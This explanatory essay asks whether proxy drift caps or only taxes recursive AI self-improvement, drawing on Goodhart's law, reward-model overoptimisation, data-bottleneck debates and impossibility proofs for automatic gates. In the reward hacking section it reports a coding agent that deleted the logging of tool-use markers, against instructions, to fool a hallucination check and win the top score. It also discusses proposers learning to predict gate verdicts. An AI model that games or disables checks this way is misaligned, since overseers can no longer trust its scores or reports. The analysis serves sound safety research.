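# Does proxy drift cap recursive self-improvement or only tax it?

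## What is proxy drift, and what would make it a cap or a tax?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which then helps build the next. The idea was theoretical for decades, but researchers have since built small working versions, and several leading AI companies now report that AI writes most of their new code. If each gain made the next one come faster, progress would keep accelerating, an outcome the literature calls an intelligence explosion.

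Recursive self-improvement needs a way to tell whether a change was an improvement. The aim is to improve true capability, which includes success on tasks that nobody has yet written down as a test. Nobody can measure that directly, so the process relies on a proxy, a measurable score such as a benchmark result or a grade from another model. Proxy drift is a growing gap between gains in the proxy and gains in true capability as the process runs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the severe case, where the score keeps rising while true capability falls. The definition here also covers the milder case, where true capability improves but lags behind the score.

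Sceptics expect drift to stop self-improvement, or to limit it to higher benchmark scores with no real gains behind them. The opposing view is that drift makes each real gain require more resources but leaves further gains possible.

### One loop at three scales

A self-improvement loop repeats four steps. Part of the system proposes a change, a test scores the changed version, an automatic procedure called the gate accepts or rejects the change based on that score, and the accepted version becomes the starting point for the next proposal.

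At the smallest scale, an AI agent edits its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with one coding agent, a program wrapped around a language model, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent read its test logs, proposed a feature and added it to its own code. The new agent attempted ten programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive and faced fifty more tasks, and the strongest candidates went on to a set of 200. Only the program around the language model changed. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

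At a larger scale, the loop changes the model itself. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studies a language model that learns from its own scored outputs. The model writes several answers to each question and grades each between 0 and 1. The procedure discards answers that score below a threshold, keeps the remaining answer in which the model has most confidence, and trains the model to produce answers like it. Because the procedure uses no outside data, any improvement has to come from the model being better at judging answers than at writing them.

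The largest loop is a whole laboratory using AI to build its next model. Here a proposal may be a new training method, the score may come from a set of internal tests, and people still make many of the decisions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say that AI already automates significant parts of this work, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They add that outsiders cannot tell how much AI has sped up the work, because laboratories do not report this systematically.

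A laboratory's loop can also slow for reasons unrelated to drift, so a slowdown alone is not evidence of drift. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop at the laboratory level and includes a delay before a better model makes research more productive, a loss of potential gain along the development pipeline, and a "frontier hardness" that makes further improvement less productive as capability advances. A long run of rising scores is not evidence of recursion either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, reserves the word for systems whose gains make them better at producing further gains, and finds this so far only in limited settings.

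### Why a score takes the place of a proof

In principle, a self-improvement loop could work without a proxy. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, which would rewrite its own code only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite would raise its expected performance. A lucky score could therefore never lead it to accept a bad change.

But such proofs are hardly ever available. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an extra tool for running tests, which may help a coding agent built on one language model but hinder one built on another. However useful the tool seems, its benefit has to be tested. Moser and colleagues argue that some improvements can't be proven even in principle. To prove that a new program beats an old one, the gate may have to prove that the old program never produces the right answer, which for some programs means proving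 that they run forever. No fixed proof system can do this in every case, so a gate that requires proof will miss infinitely many improvements.

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with an experiment. They state that this assumes a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates that an agent is better at coding, and so better at modifying itself. If that assumption is false, the loop selects the wrong agents, which then write the next round of changes.

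Moser and colleagues point out that an automatic gate must also return an answer in finite time, while a program's quality may depend on what it does over an unlimited run. The gate cannot measure anything that happens after the time limit. They construct a chain of updates in which the timed score rises at every step while the true score falls.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general principle behind drift comes from economics. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

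That slogan covers several mechanisms whose long-run consequences differ. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so picking the highest score partly selects for luck. The extremal kind arises when selection pushes a system outside the range in which the proxy tracked the goal, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge can measure accurately. Causal failures come from acting on the measure directly, as when a teacher alters students' grades, which teaches them nothing. The adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims. The stock example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

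Much of the machine learning discussion of proxy drift uses the term reward hacking, which means raising the score without accomplishing the intended task. When the working text of Zhang and colleagues' language model grew very long, the model tended to write out a command and an invented result without running the command. They set their system to fix this, and scored each new agent with a check that relied on markers the program logged whenever the model actually used a tool. One agent earned the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had deleted the logging of the markers, against instructions, so the check could no longer detect the invented results, which continued. A more honest agent in the same run scored 1.67, so a gate that simply keeps the highest score would have kept the agent that deleted the logging.

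Self-grading is open to the same problem. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) treats an agent's own verdict that it has finished a task as a hackable proxy, and argues that more capable agents will be better at satisfying it without improving real-world outcomes.

Drift does not require cheating, though. A score will also drift if it is noisy or covers only part of the ability. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score typically goes with real quality early in training, but surface features come to dominate the score once the model produces outputs unlike those that shaped it. A proxy that avoids these problems is very hard to find. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and show that over the full range of possible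 behaviours, including random ones, this holds only in trivial cases.

### Held-out tests and the transfer fraction

The number that a loop is raising cannot by itself reveal drift. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) points out that a score can rise because the system became more capable or because it changed what counts as success, and that the two cases look identical from within. The standard remedy is a held-out test, which is used only to check whether the gains are real and never for training or selection.

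Zhang and colleagues ran such a check between two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent and 30.7% for an agent evolved on Polyglot itself. It therefore achieved nearly nine tenths of the improvement that came from evolving on Polyglot directly. Far less carried over in the opposite direction. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%, while the agent evolved on SWE-bench reached 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues take the gains in both directions as a sign of general skill. That is a fair interpretation, but the difference in size suggests that how much carries over depends heavily on which benchmark the agent evolved on.

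The transfer fraction measures proxy drift as the gain in true capability per unit of gain in the proxy, with both on the same scale. If a benchmark indicates that the length of job a system can complete has doubled twice, but in real work it has doubled only once, the transfer fraction is 0.5. A fraction of 1 means there is no drift, zero means the score rises with no gain in true capability, and a negative fraction means the system gets worse as its score improves. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) formally defines a related quantity, a coefficient of alignment between proxy and goal. In the paper, this coefficient decays as the loop optimises the proxy, which limits self-improvement in the long run.

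Any estimate of the fraction is rough, because a held-out test is also a proxy for true capability. The loop has not yet optimized against it, but the test stops being held out once its results influence which changes are kept.

### The arithmetic of a cap and a tax

Drift is a cap if it stops true capability from growing, however long the loop runs. It is a tax if it makes each real gain take more time, computing power or labour but leaves further gains possible. An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

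If the proxy rises by 1 unit every round, and the transfer fraction starts at 1 and shrinks by a fifth each round, the real gains are 1, 0.8, 0.64, and so on. They add up to 3.36 after five rounds and 4.46 after ten. Drift is a cap in this case because the total never passes 5, however high the proxy rises.

Now suppose that the fraction shrinks in the same way but never falls below 0.3. From the seventh round on, every round adds 0.3 units of true capability. After 100 rounds the real gain is about 32, against 100 on the proxy. The proxy overstates the gain by a factor of about three, but true capability keeps growing without limit, so the drift is a tax and not a cap.

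The loop's operators can also refresh the proxy, which means replacing or strengthening it so that it tracks true capability again. They might write harder tests, collect new human judgements, or re-run old tests under a longer time limit, as Moser and colleagues recommend doing from time to time. They might also use grounding, which means scoring changes by outcomes outside the loop, such as measured running time, laboratory results or sales. Suppose that a refresh every five rounds restores the fraction to 1 and takes two rounds, during which the loop stands idle. The loop then gains 3.36 units every seven rounds of elapsed time, or 0.48 a round, indefinitely. A loop that never stopped to refresh would gain more over the first seven rounds, 3.95 units. By the fourteenth round the refreshed loop is ahead, 6.7 units to 4.8, and it stays ahead.

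All of that depends on refreshes staying quick. If each one takes twice as long as the last (two rounds, then four, then eight), real gain grows only with the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the elapsed time eventually adds about 3.36 units.

| Real gain after this much elapsed time | 7 rounds | 70 rounds | 700 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction shrinks by a fifth each round | 3.95 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
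| Same, but never below 0.3 | 3.99 | 22.9 | 212 |
| Refresh every five rounds, taking two rounds each | 3.36 | 33.6 | 336 |
| Refresh every five rounds, each taking twice as long as the last | 3.36 | 16.8 | 30.3 |

The bottom row is still a tax by the definition above, because the gain has no ceiling. But the loop reaches a real gain of about 30 after 555 rounds and needs some 262,000 rounds to reach 60. For anyone planning over years, that is hard to distinguish from a cap. A laboratory could reduce the slowdown by preparing new tests while the old ones are still in use, but the doubling effort required would soon outweigh that benefit.

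The example also shows that a fraction falling toward zero does not by itself establish a cap. If the fraction falls as 1, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, it approaches zero, but the total still grows without limit, reaching 5.2 after a hundred rounds and 14.4 after a million. For there to be a cap, the fraction must fall fast enough that the sum of all future gains is finite. Refreshing does not guarantee that there is no cap. If each refresh restores the fraction to only four fifths of its previous starting level, the total can never exceed 16.8, even if the refreshes take no time.

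The remaining case is worse than a cap. If the fraction starts at 1 and drops by 0.2 every round, it reaches zero in the sixth round and then turns negative. True capability peaks at 3 units and is back where it started after the eleventh round, when the proxy shows a gain of 11. Once the fraction is negative, every further round does harm, and the only useful thing to do is stop the loop or go back to an earlier version.

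### Which of these shapes turn up in experiments

Small experiments on language models have produced most of these curves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which are models that learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they let a large reward model play the part of the human and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the small imitators and watched what the large model made of the results. One of their methods was simply to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method the true score followed

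$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the size of the imitator. The curve rises to a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, passing its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Since the proxy score rises very roughly in proportion to $d$, the transfer fraction declines in something like a straight line and goes below zero, which is the harmful case in the invented example. Larger imitators, and imitators with more training data, reached higher true scores.

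Gao and colleagues also worked out the effect of random error alone. If true quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected real gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain, equal to the variance of true quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, the share is one half, however hard anyone optimises. Noise of this kind therefore puts a floor under the transfer fraction, so it can only tax self-improvement, not cap it. The fall in the true score that Gao and colleagues observed must have another source, either noise that breaks these assumptions or one of the other Goodhart mechanisms. Sceptics who argue for a cap therefore need to show more than that proxies are noisy.

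Their proxy stayed fixed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a similar setup to test refreshing the proxy. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the current model's answers, retrained the reward model, and optimised the language model against it. The gap between proxy and true score narrowed from round to round. With only one round, heavy optimisation drove the true score below zero. The true score stayed positive under heavy optimisation when they refreshed the reward model and restarted the language model from its original version each round. But the gains tapered off after about three rounds, some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every design they tested, and models that had already over-optimised badly were hard to recover. These results show that a refresh can raise the fraction without fully restoring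 it, and that a late refresh may not undo the damage, but four rounds with a small model (410 million parameters) cannot show whether the gains eventually reach a ceiling.

In Sun and colleagues' account, a model that trains on its own graded answers improves quickly at first and then levels off, as it would under a cap. Each pass through the data closes a constant proportion of the remaining gap, as with the real gains in the invented example. The curve fit several models well. But the gains stop because the model becomes as good at writing answers as it is at judging them, which leaves it nothing more to learn from. A loop can therefore stall this way without any drift. Sun and colleagues also measured progress by the model's confidence in its own answers, which usually rises with ability but is not the same thing. Adding outside data to the judging step raised the limit, and the stage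 at which it was added made little difference.

Whether drift caps a loop or taxes it depends on how fast the transfer fraction falls, whether it has a floor, and how quickly the resources needed to refresh the proxy grow. These can compensate for one another. A fraction that collapses within a few rounds does little lasting damage if good new tests are easy to make, and if the floor is high enough, the loop can keep improving however many resources a refresh takes. Drift is a cap only if the fraction falls quickly towards zero or below it and refreshing also becomes impossible or restores less and less each time. If only one of these happens, drift is a tax, although a heavy enough tax could still rule out an intelligence explosion.

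## Why do sceptics think a closed loop will stall?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes the most developed sceptical argument in his essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He gives a reason why a loop's operators could not refresh its proxy, at least from inside a data centre.

Reed was answering a widespread expectation. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. Reed accepts that AI may take over AI research, but he denies that systems far better than people in every other field would quickly follow. In the scenario *AI 2027*, they follow within about a year.

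Other sceptics expect a slowdown even without drift. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and cites an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014. Reed instead worries about what the loop can learn from and how anyone inside it could check the result.

### The argument

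Reed's case has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems get good at a task by practising it.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example does not help where no examples exist.
4. Simulation cannot supply the missing data. The AI researchers could not judge success at tasks they did not yet understand, and some of the data comes into being only when people trade.
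5. So for most fields outside coding, the data will come only from putting AI models to work throughout the economy.

Sceptics conclude that a loop isolated in a data centre would only appear to approach superintelligence. Its scores would rise, but the gains would not carry over to the outside world.

The essay drew little direct criticism. The few comments on the forum copy, *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, were broadly sympathetic, and none challenged a premise in detail. The most thorough opposing case appeared four months later in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that has produced several analyses of how an intelligence explosion might unfold.

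### Practice and the transfer of learning

Reed cites the unevenness of current models as evidence that practice matters. He notes that AI has outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but is not close to practising law, and that it still loses at tic-tac-toe. He also points to how companies add new skills. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a purpose-built environment and training reinforces whatever scored well. According to Reed, Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, says each one takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix one failure in a leading model.

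Dwarkesh Patel had already drawn a similar inference in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that companies would have little reason to build skills such as using Excel into their models if they expected the models to learn on the job soon.

Forethought agrees that trained networks generalise badly, but argues that learning methods generalise well. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the AlphaZero method mastered both games. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began as a way of processing text and now handles images, sound and robot control. If that pattern holds, the loop has to find a better way of learning, which can then learn each profession from a modest amount of data, rather than practise every profession itself.

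Chess and Go both have exact rules and an undisputed winner, so AlphaZero could practise against itself at enormous speed, which nobody can do with a legal negotiation. The Transformer is better evidence that methods transfer between fields, because text and robot control have much less in common. But both examples are successes chosen in hindsight, so they do not show how many methods looked good in one field and failed in the next.

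Reed doubts that automated researchers in a closed loop could tell a better learning method from a worse one without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers have failed to solve for most of a century. Both sides appeal to evolution. Forethought observes that human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah but also works for string theory, while Reed stresses that evolution had a diverse set of problems to select on.

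Forethought's practical answer is a form of held-out test. The company would develop a method on coding and maths problems, check how well it worked for learning World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or a government's IT systems, and repeat until a method transferred. This would expose a method that suits only coding, but might miss one that suits only tasks a computer can run and score. The test also becomes less independent with each repetition. Forethought would therefore include a few real-world tasks, but a loop that uses them is no longer isolated.

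### Tasks that nobody has recorded

Reed argues that for most jobs, the text models learn from describes the work or gives advice about it, but does not record anyone doing it step by step. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now.

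The usual answer is that models could learn far more from each example. Forethought estimates that current language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person processes in a lifetime, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But Reed attributes most past efficiency gains to better data, and Forethought concedes that nobody is sure how much better language models have become at learning from data.

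Reed's deeper objection is that even a better learning method learns nothing from zero examples. That is true, but a company can collect examples. Forethought suggests that a thousand people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience per job in four months. A method that learned as efficiently as a person would need only a small part of that.

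Reed told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he would expect the first attempt to use the recordings to fail. Learning how to use them would take more time, and such frictions could add several years to an AI takeoff. Employers might also refuse to take part, since their know-how often keeps competitors out.

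But both sides agree that a sealed data centre would not by itself produce an expert in every trade. Filming people at work is contact with the economy, and Forethought states outright that AI will still need real-world data to learn real-world jobs. It disagrees with Reed about how much data AI will need and how long collecting it would take.

### Judging success from the inside

A loop could run out of practice material while its scores stayed accurate, and its operators would see it level off. Drift is a separate problem, raised by the claim that nobody inside the data centre could tell whether simulated practice was working. Reed asks how the score on a become-president test could, by itself, show that one version of Claude, Anthropic's model, had made the next version better at becoming president. As a present-day parallel, he cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost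 half of the SWE-bench fixes that automatic graders accept.

Forethought replies that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, so human experts can already build training tasks they could not do themselves. This argument is convincing for a mathematical proof or a program that has to run faster, but much less so for a campaign strategy, which can look excellent and still fail when someone runs the campaign. The advantage of checking over solving can also disappear, as it did for the self-grading models that Sun and colleagues trained.

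Reed has another objection to simulation, which he calls more fundamental and more speculative. He argues that what customers want becomes known only when they choose, so the information does not exist before the trade, and even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not generate it. He associates the idea with the economist Friedrich Hayek and credits Ludwig von Mises with an earlier version. He illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, but within about five minutes of play the plan no longer predicts anything.

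This argument is too narrow to support Reed's conclusion. It applies where success depends on what other people will choose, as in selling, negotiating or winning elections. A cure for Alzheimer's disease, one of his own examples, depends mainly on biology, and the obstacle there is that experiments take time. The argument also gives little indication of how much trade a system would have to observe. The founders of a new firm have no sales data either, and good ones learn a lot from their first few customers. A fast learner who lost one game of Twilight Imperium would have a much better plan for the next.

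The shortage would last longer if the tasks that models need to learn kept changing. Reed credits this possibility to Herbie Bradley, whose social media posts helped shape Reed's essay. As AI takes over some tasks, the mix of tasks left in the economy may shift, making it hard to train a model for the new mix without deploying the current model. Existing data would then go out of date, and the company would have to keep collecting more.

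### AI research as a real task

A laboratory does have access to one real workplace, its own. Forethought points out that when AI systems do AI research, the company has unrestricted access to the job it wants them to do. It can study what goes wrong and design training to fix it. If a system makes a piece of training software run twice as fast, the company has a real gain that does not depend on a benchmark. Reed concedes part of this in a footnote. He makes an exception for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, and says that Anthropic clearly benefits from being its own customer.

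He has since argued that the exception does not cover AI research as a whole. He told Transformer that an intelligence explosion would need new data even to master the process of researching new models. That process involves much more than coding, including research taste, coordinating dozens of projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities, and people carry much of the knowledge in their heads. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds reinforcement learning environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts limits this work. He gave the example of how few top specialists there are in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

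Forethought largely accepts the point for this early stage, saying that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, especially if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly. It also describes an obstacle, which it calls the paradigm tax, that would arise only once the automated researchers were succeeding. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs. No such material would exist for a technique that an AI system had just invented. A system that matched human researchers on the techniques it inherited could therefore do worse than them on the ones it created, until it had generated enough practice material or become a better learner.

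Training data presents a similar problem. Companies currently improve it by paying experts for demonstrations or by copying complex software that people have built. Once models surpass the best people, they must produce better examples themselves, which takes a lot of time and compute. Forethought would be surprised if these effects together more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. This is only a judgement, but it comes from someone who set out to find strong bottlenecks.

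### Companies that are already deployed

No leading AI company runs a sealed data centre. Customers already use these companies' models, and some data from that use can return as training data if the customers allow it. This makes Reed's isolated loop look artificial, but it barely weakens his wider view, since he expects progress to come from deployment. He quotes Bradley's warning against treating an AI laboratory as “a black box separate from the world”. He also accepts that a laboratory could recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and fitting the workers with cameras and motion sensors, though this would be slow and very expensive.

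Reed cites Patel as holding a version of Reed's view, and Patel expects deployment to drive an intelligence explosion. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he imagined copies of one model taking jobs across the economy, learning at work as people do, and pooling what they learned, so that one system would in effect be learning every job at once. He thought this system might become superintelligent quite quickly even if nobody improved its algorithms further, and called this a “broadly deployed intelligence explosion”.

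The obstacle was that AI lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person. In December he predicted that continual learning would arrive in stages and that rivals would copy each advance, which would keep the first company to make progress from getting far ahead.

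Patel, one of the best-known advocates of learning through deployment, has since made his timetable much shorter. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that in November 2026 Patel expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. Patel expected these systems to lead to AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier.

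### Three claims about closed loops

Sceptics often conflate three claims: that no loop can keep improving, that an isolated loop cannot become generally capable, and that a loop can become generally capable only at the speed of deployment.

Some sceptics come close to saying that no loop can keep improving without outside help. Salvaggio compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. This is evidence that current agents have poor research judgement, but it does not show that a self-improvement loop degrades, because the agents were not improving themselves. Will Pearson, commenting on *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence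 Explosion?* in March 2025, also expected Goodhart's law to undermine software if no human evaluated it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues more formally that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation guarantee that a trained system will deviate systematically from its intended objective, however well that objective is specified. That doesn't show that the loop must stall, because a transfer fraction that stays below 1 but well above zero only taxes it.

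Reed thinks an isolated loop cannot become generally capable, but he does not claim that every loop must stall. He exempts coding, and he says he does not think superintelligence is impossible. The limit he describes would be a cap only in fields where the loop can neither practise nor check its work, and only while the company keeps it isolated.

He also holds that a loop can become generally capable only at the speed of deployment. This is a tax rather than a cap, because true capability keeps growing as fast as the outside world supplies new problems and verdicts on attempted solutions. Transformer reads the wider debate similarly, finding that the two sides disagree far more about when than about whether. Reed describes a takeoff that lasts several years longer. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of an intelligence explosion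 inside the laboratories.

### How often the loop has to wait

Whether this tax would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on the form of the delay as much as on its size. Forethought gives an example in which AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a data bottleneck makes each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and 1.5 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

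Reed, however, describes interaction with the world "in serial time", which suggests a wait that faster research cannot shorten. Suppose the pattern in Forethought's example continued, with each step taking a quarter as long as the one before, but every step also needed three months of real-world feedback. The effect over ten steps would be as follows.

| Kind of delay | First step | Second step | Tenth step | All ten steps |
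|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month | Under a minute | 5.3 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 6 months | 1.5 months | Under a minute | 8 months |
| Every step needs three extra months | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months | 35 months |

No real process would reach steps of under a minute, but the comparison shows the effect of a fixed wait. The loop keeps improving, but its steps level off at about three months each instead of continuing to get shorter.

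Forethought avoids this result because, in its account, most of the waiting happens once, after the loop has found a learning method efficient enough to absorb whatever data it receives. The loop would have to wait repeatedly if Bradley is right that the tasks keep changing, or if Reed is right that choosing between learning methods takes fresh real problems each time. So far both sides have argued mainly by analogy, with Forethought citing AlphaZero and the Transformer, and Reed citing markets and board games.

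## Does mathematics show that drift must happen?

Several researchers have proved that no automatic gate can judge every possible change correctly, and that with some kinds of faulty score, choosing the very highest scorers gains nothing. Neither result means that a real loop must stall. In these models, whether drift caps improvement or only taxes it depends on the assumptions about the proxy's errors, and a loop's operators can check only some of those assumptions.

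### A candidate that defeats any gate

Moser and colleagues ask whether an automatic gate could accept every real improvement and nothing else. They treat an AI agent as a program with a very simple true score, which is 1 if the program eventually stops and outputs 1 on one fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The gate receives the current program and a proposed replacement, and it must always stop and either accept or reject the replacement.

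Suppose that a perfect gate existed, and that the current program scores 0. Someone could then write a replacement that runs the gate on its own code and acts against the verdict. If the gate accepts the replacement, the replacement outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a change that improves nothing. If the gate rejects it, the replacement outputs 1, so the gate has turned away a real improvement. The gate is wrong either way, so no perfect gate exists. (The replacement needs access to its own description, which a classical result called Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees.)

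The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues show that a search procedure must also fail in some cases, even if it only has to return one real improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one. A randomized gate also fails if it must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

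This limits what anyone can guarantee about a gate, but we can infer little from it about how often a gate will go wrong. A laboratory only needs a gate that is right about most of the changes its system proposes, not about every conceivable program. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems describe the worst case and do not imply that self-improvement is impossible or that nobody can build useful gates for restricted settings. The theorems also don't apply to a gate that consults a person.

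The result is most relevant where the proposing system can predict the gate's verdicts, which doesn't require access to the gate's code. Moser and colleagues note that a proposer could learn to predict them from past acceptances and rejections, or from a reviewer's comments. Generating proposals without any such feedback would block the construction, but it would also remove much of what makes the loop useful.

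### What a time limit restores

The impossibility disappears once the gate works within fixed limits. Moser and colleagues set a maximum running time for each test, a maximum number of proposals, and a maximum time for generating each proposal. The gate can then run every candidate. It accepts only a candidate whose timed score is higher than the current program's, and it finds one if the list contains any. A self-referring candidate, which would have to run the whole gate inside itself, now runs out of time and scores zero, because testing all the candidates takes longer than the limit for any one of them.

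These guarantees cover only the timed score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of harmful updates that can be illustrated with six tasks. The original program solves all six but exceeds the time limit on each. Each update brings one slow task within the limit but leaves the program unable to solve another slow one at all.

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Timed score | True score |
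|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that measured the timed score perfectly would accept all three updates, and the program would be able to solve one fewer task after each. The transfer fraction is −1 for each update, even though nobody is cheating and no program refers to itself.

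The damage in this example is limited, though, because a timed test can miss a success but never counts a failure as one. The true score is therefore always at least as high as the timed score. After the third update both are 3, so the next accepted update must also raise the true score. If the loop continued until the timed score reached 6, the program would again solve all six tasks. A time limit alone can't hold down true capability on a fixed list of tasks while the timed score keeps rising. A lasting loss requires a test that awards points for failures, or a decline in abilities that the list leaves out.

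The occasional longer tests that Moser and colleagues recommend would catch the loss early. A long test after the first update would show a fall from 6 to 5, and the operators could go back to the original program. They say it is an open question how fast drift could grow if the proposing system adapted to the schedule of long tests.

### When half of every gain is real

Ordinary measurement error also causes drift, without any such construction. Suppose a loop generates 1,000 candidates whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test adds independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 1,000 normal draws is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6.

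Gao and colleagues' variance formula implies that half of that score is real, so the winner's true value is about 2.3. A perfect test would have found a candidate with a true value of 3.24. With a million candidates, the winner would score about 6.9 and have a true value of about 3.4. Testing more candidates brings diminishing returns, as it would with a perfect test.

A loop can repeat this, adding another 2.3 units of true value every round, if each round's winner produces new variants that differ from one another as much as the last ones did. This kind of error then reduces the gain by the same amount each round but does not cap the total.

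### When harder selection gains nothing

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of that size. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. A speed test could have heavy-tailed errors if a bug occasionally made it record a running time close to zero, because each mistake would look like an enormous improvement.

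In one model, Kwa and colleagues consider a loop that keeps only candidates whose scores exceed a threshold, and the threshold rises without limit. They prove that if the error in the scores is heavy-tailed, and large errors are sufficiently more common than large true values, the survivors' average true value falls back to the average for all candidates. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the survivors' average true value grows without limit. Both results assume that the error is independent of the true value.

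This is because the most likely cause of a very high score depends on how the errors are distributed. With normal errors, it is a good candidate that was also lucky, but with heavy-tailed errors it is a single huge error, so the loop can't use the score to judge whether the candidate is good.

A calculation shows how quickly this takes effect. True values again have a standard deviation of 1, but the error now has a variance of 3. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example.

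| Candidate's score | Average true value with normal errors | Average true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 7.5 | 0.13 |

About one candidate in a thousand scores above 10 when errors are heavy-tailed, compared with less than one in a million when errors are normal. But at a score of 3, the test with heavy-tailed errors is the better one. Anyone who checked only candidates with moderately high scores would conclude that the test was reliable, then get worse results by searching harder.

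This caps what harder selection against one test can achieve, which is not quite the same as capping the loop. A loop that selected candidates scoring about 3 would still gain about 1 unit a round, as long as each round's errors were new. It could get stuck if its gate compared each candidate with the highest score ever recorded, because after one lucky score of 30, hardly any real improvement would pass. Scoring the current version again each round would fix this, unless the 30 came from an exploit that works every time.

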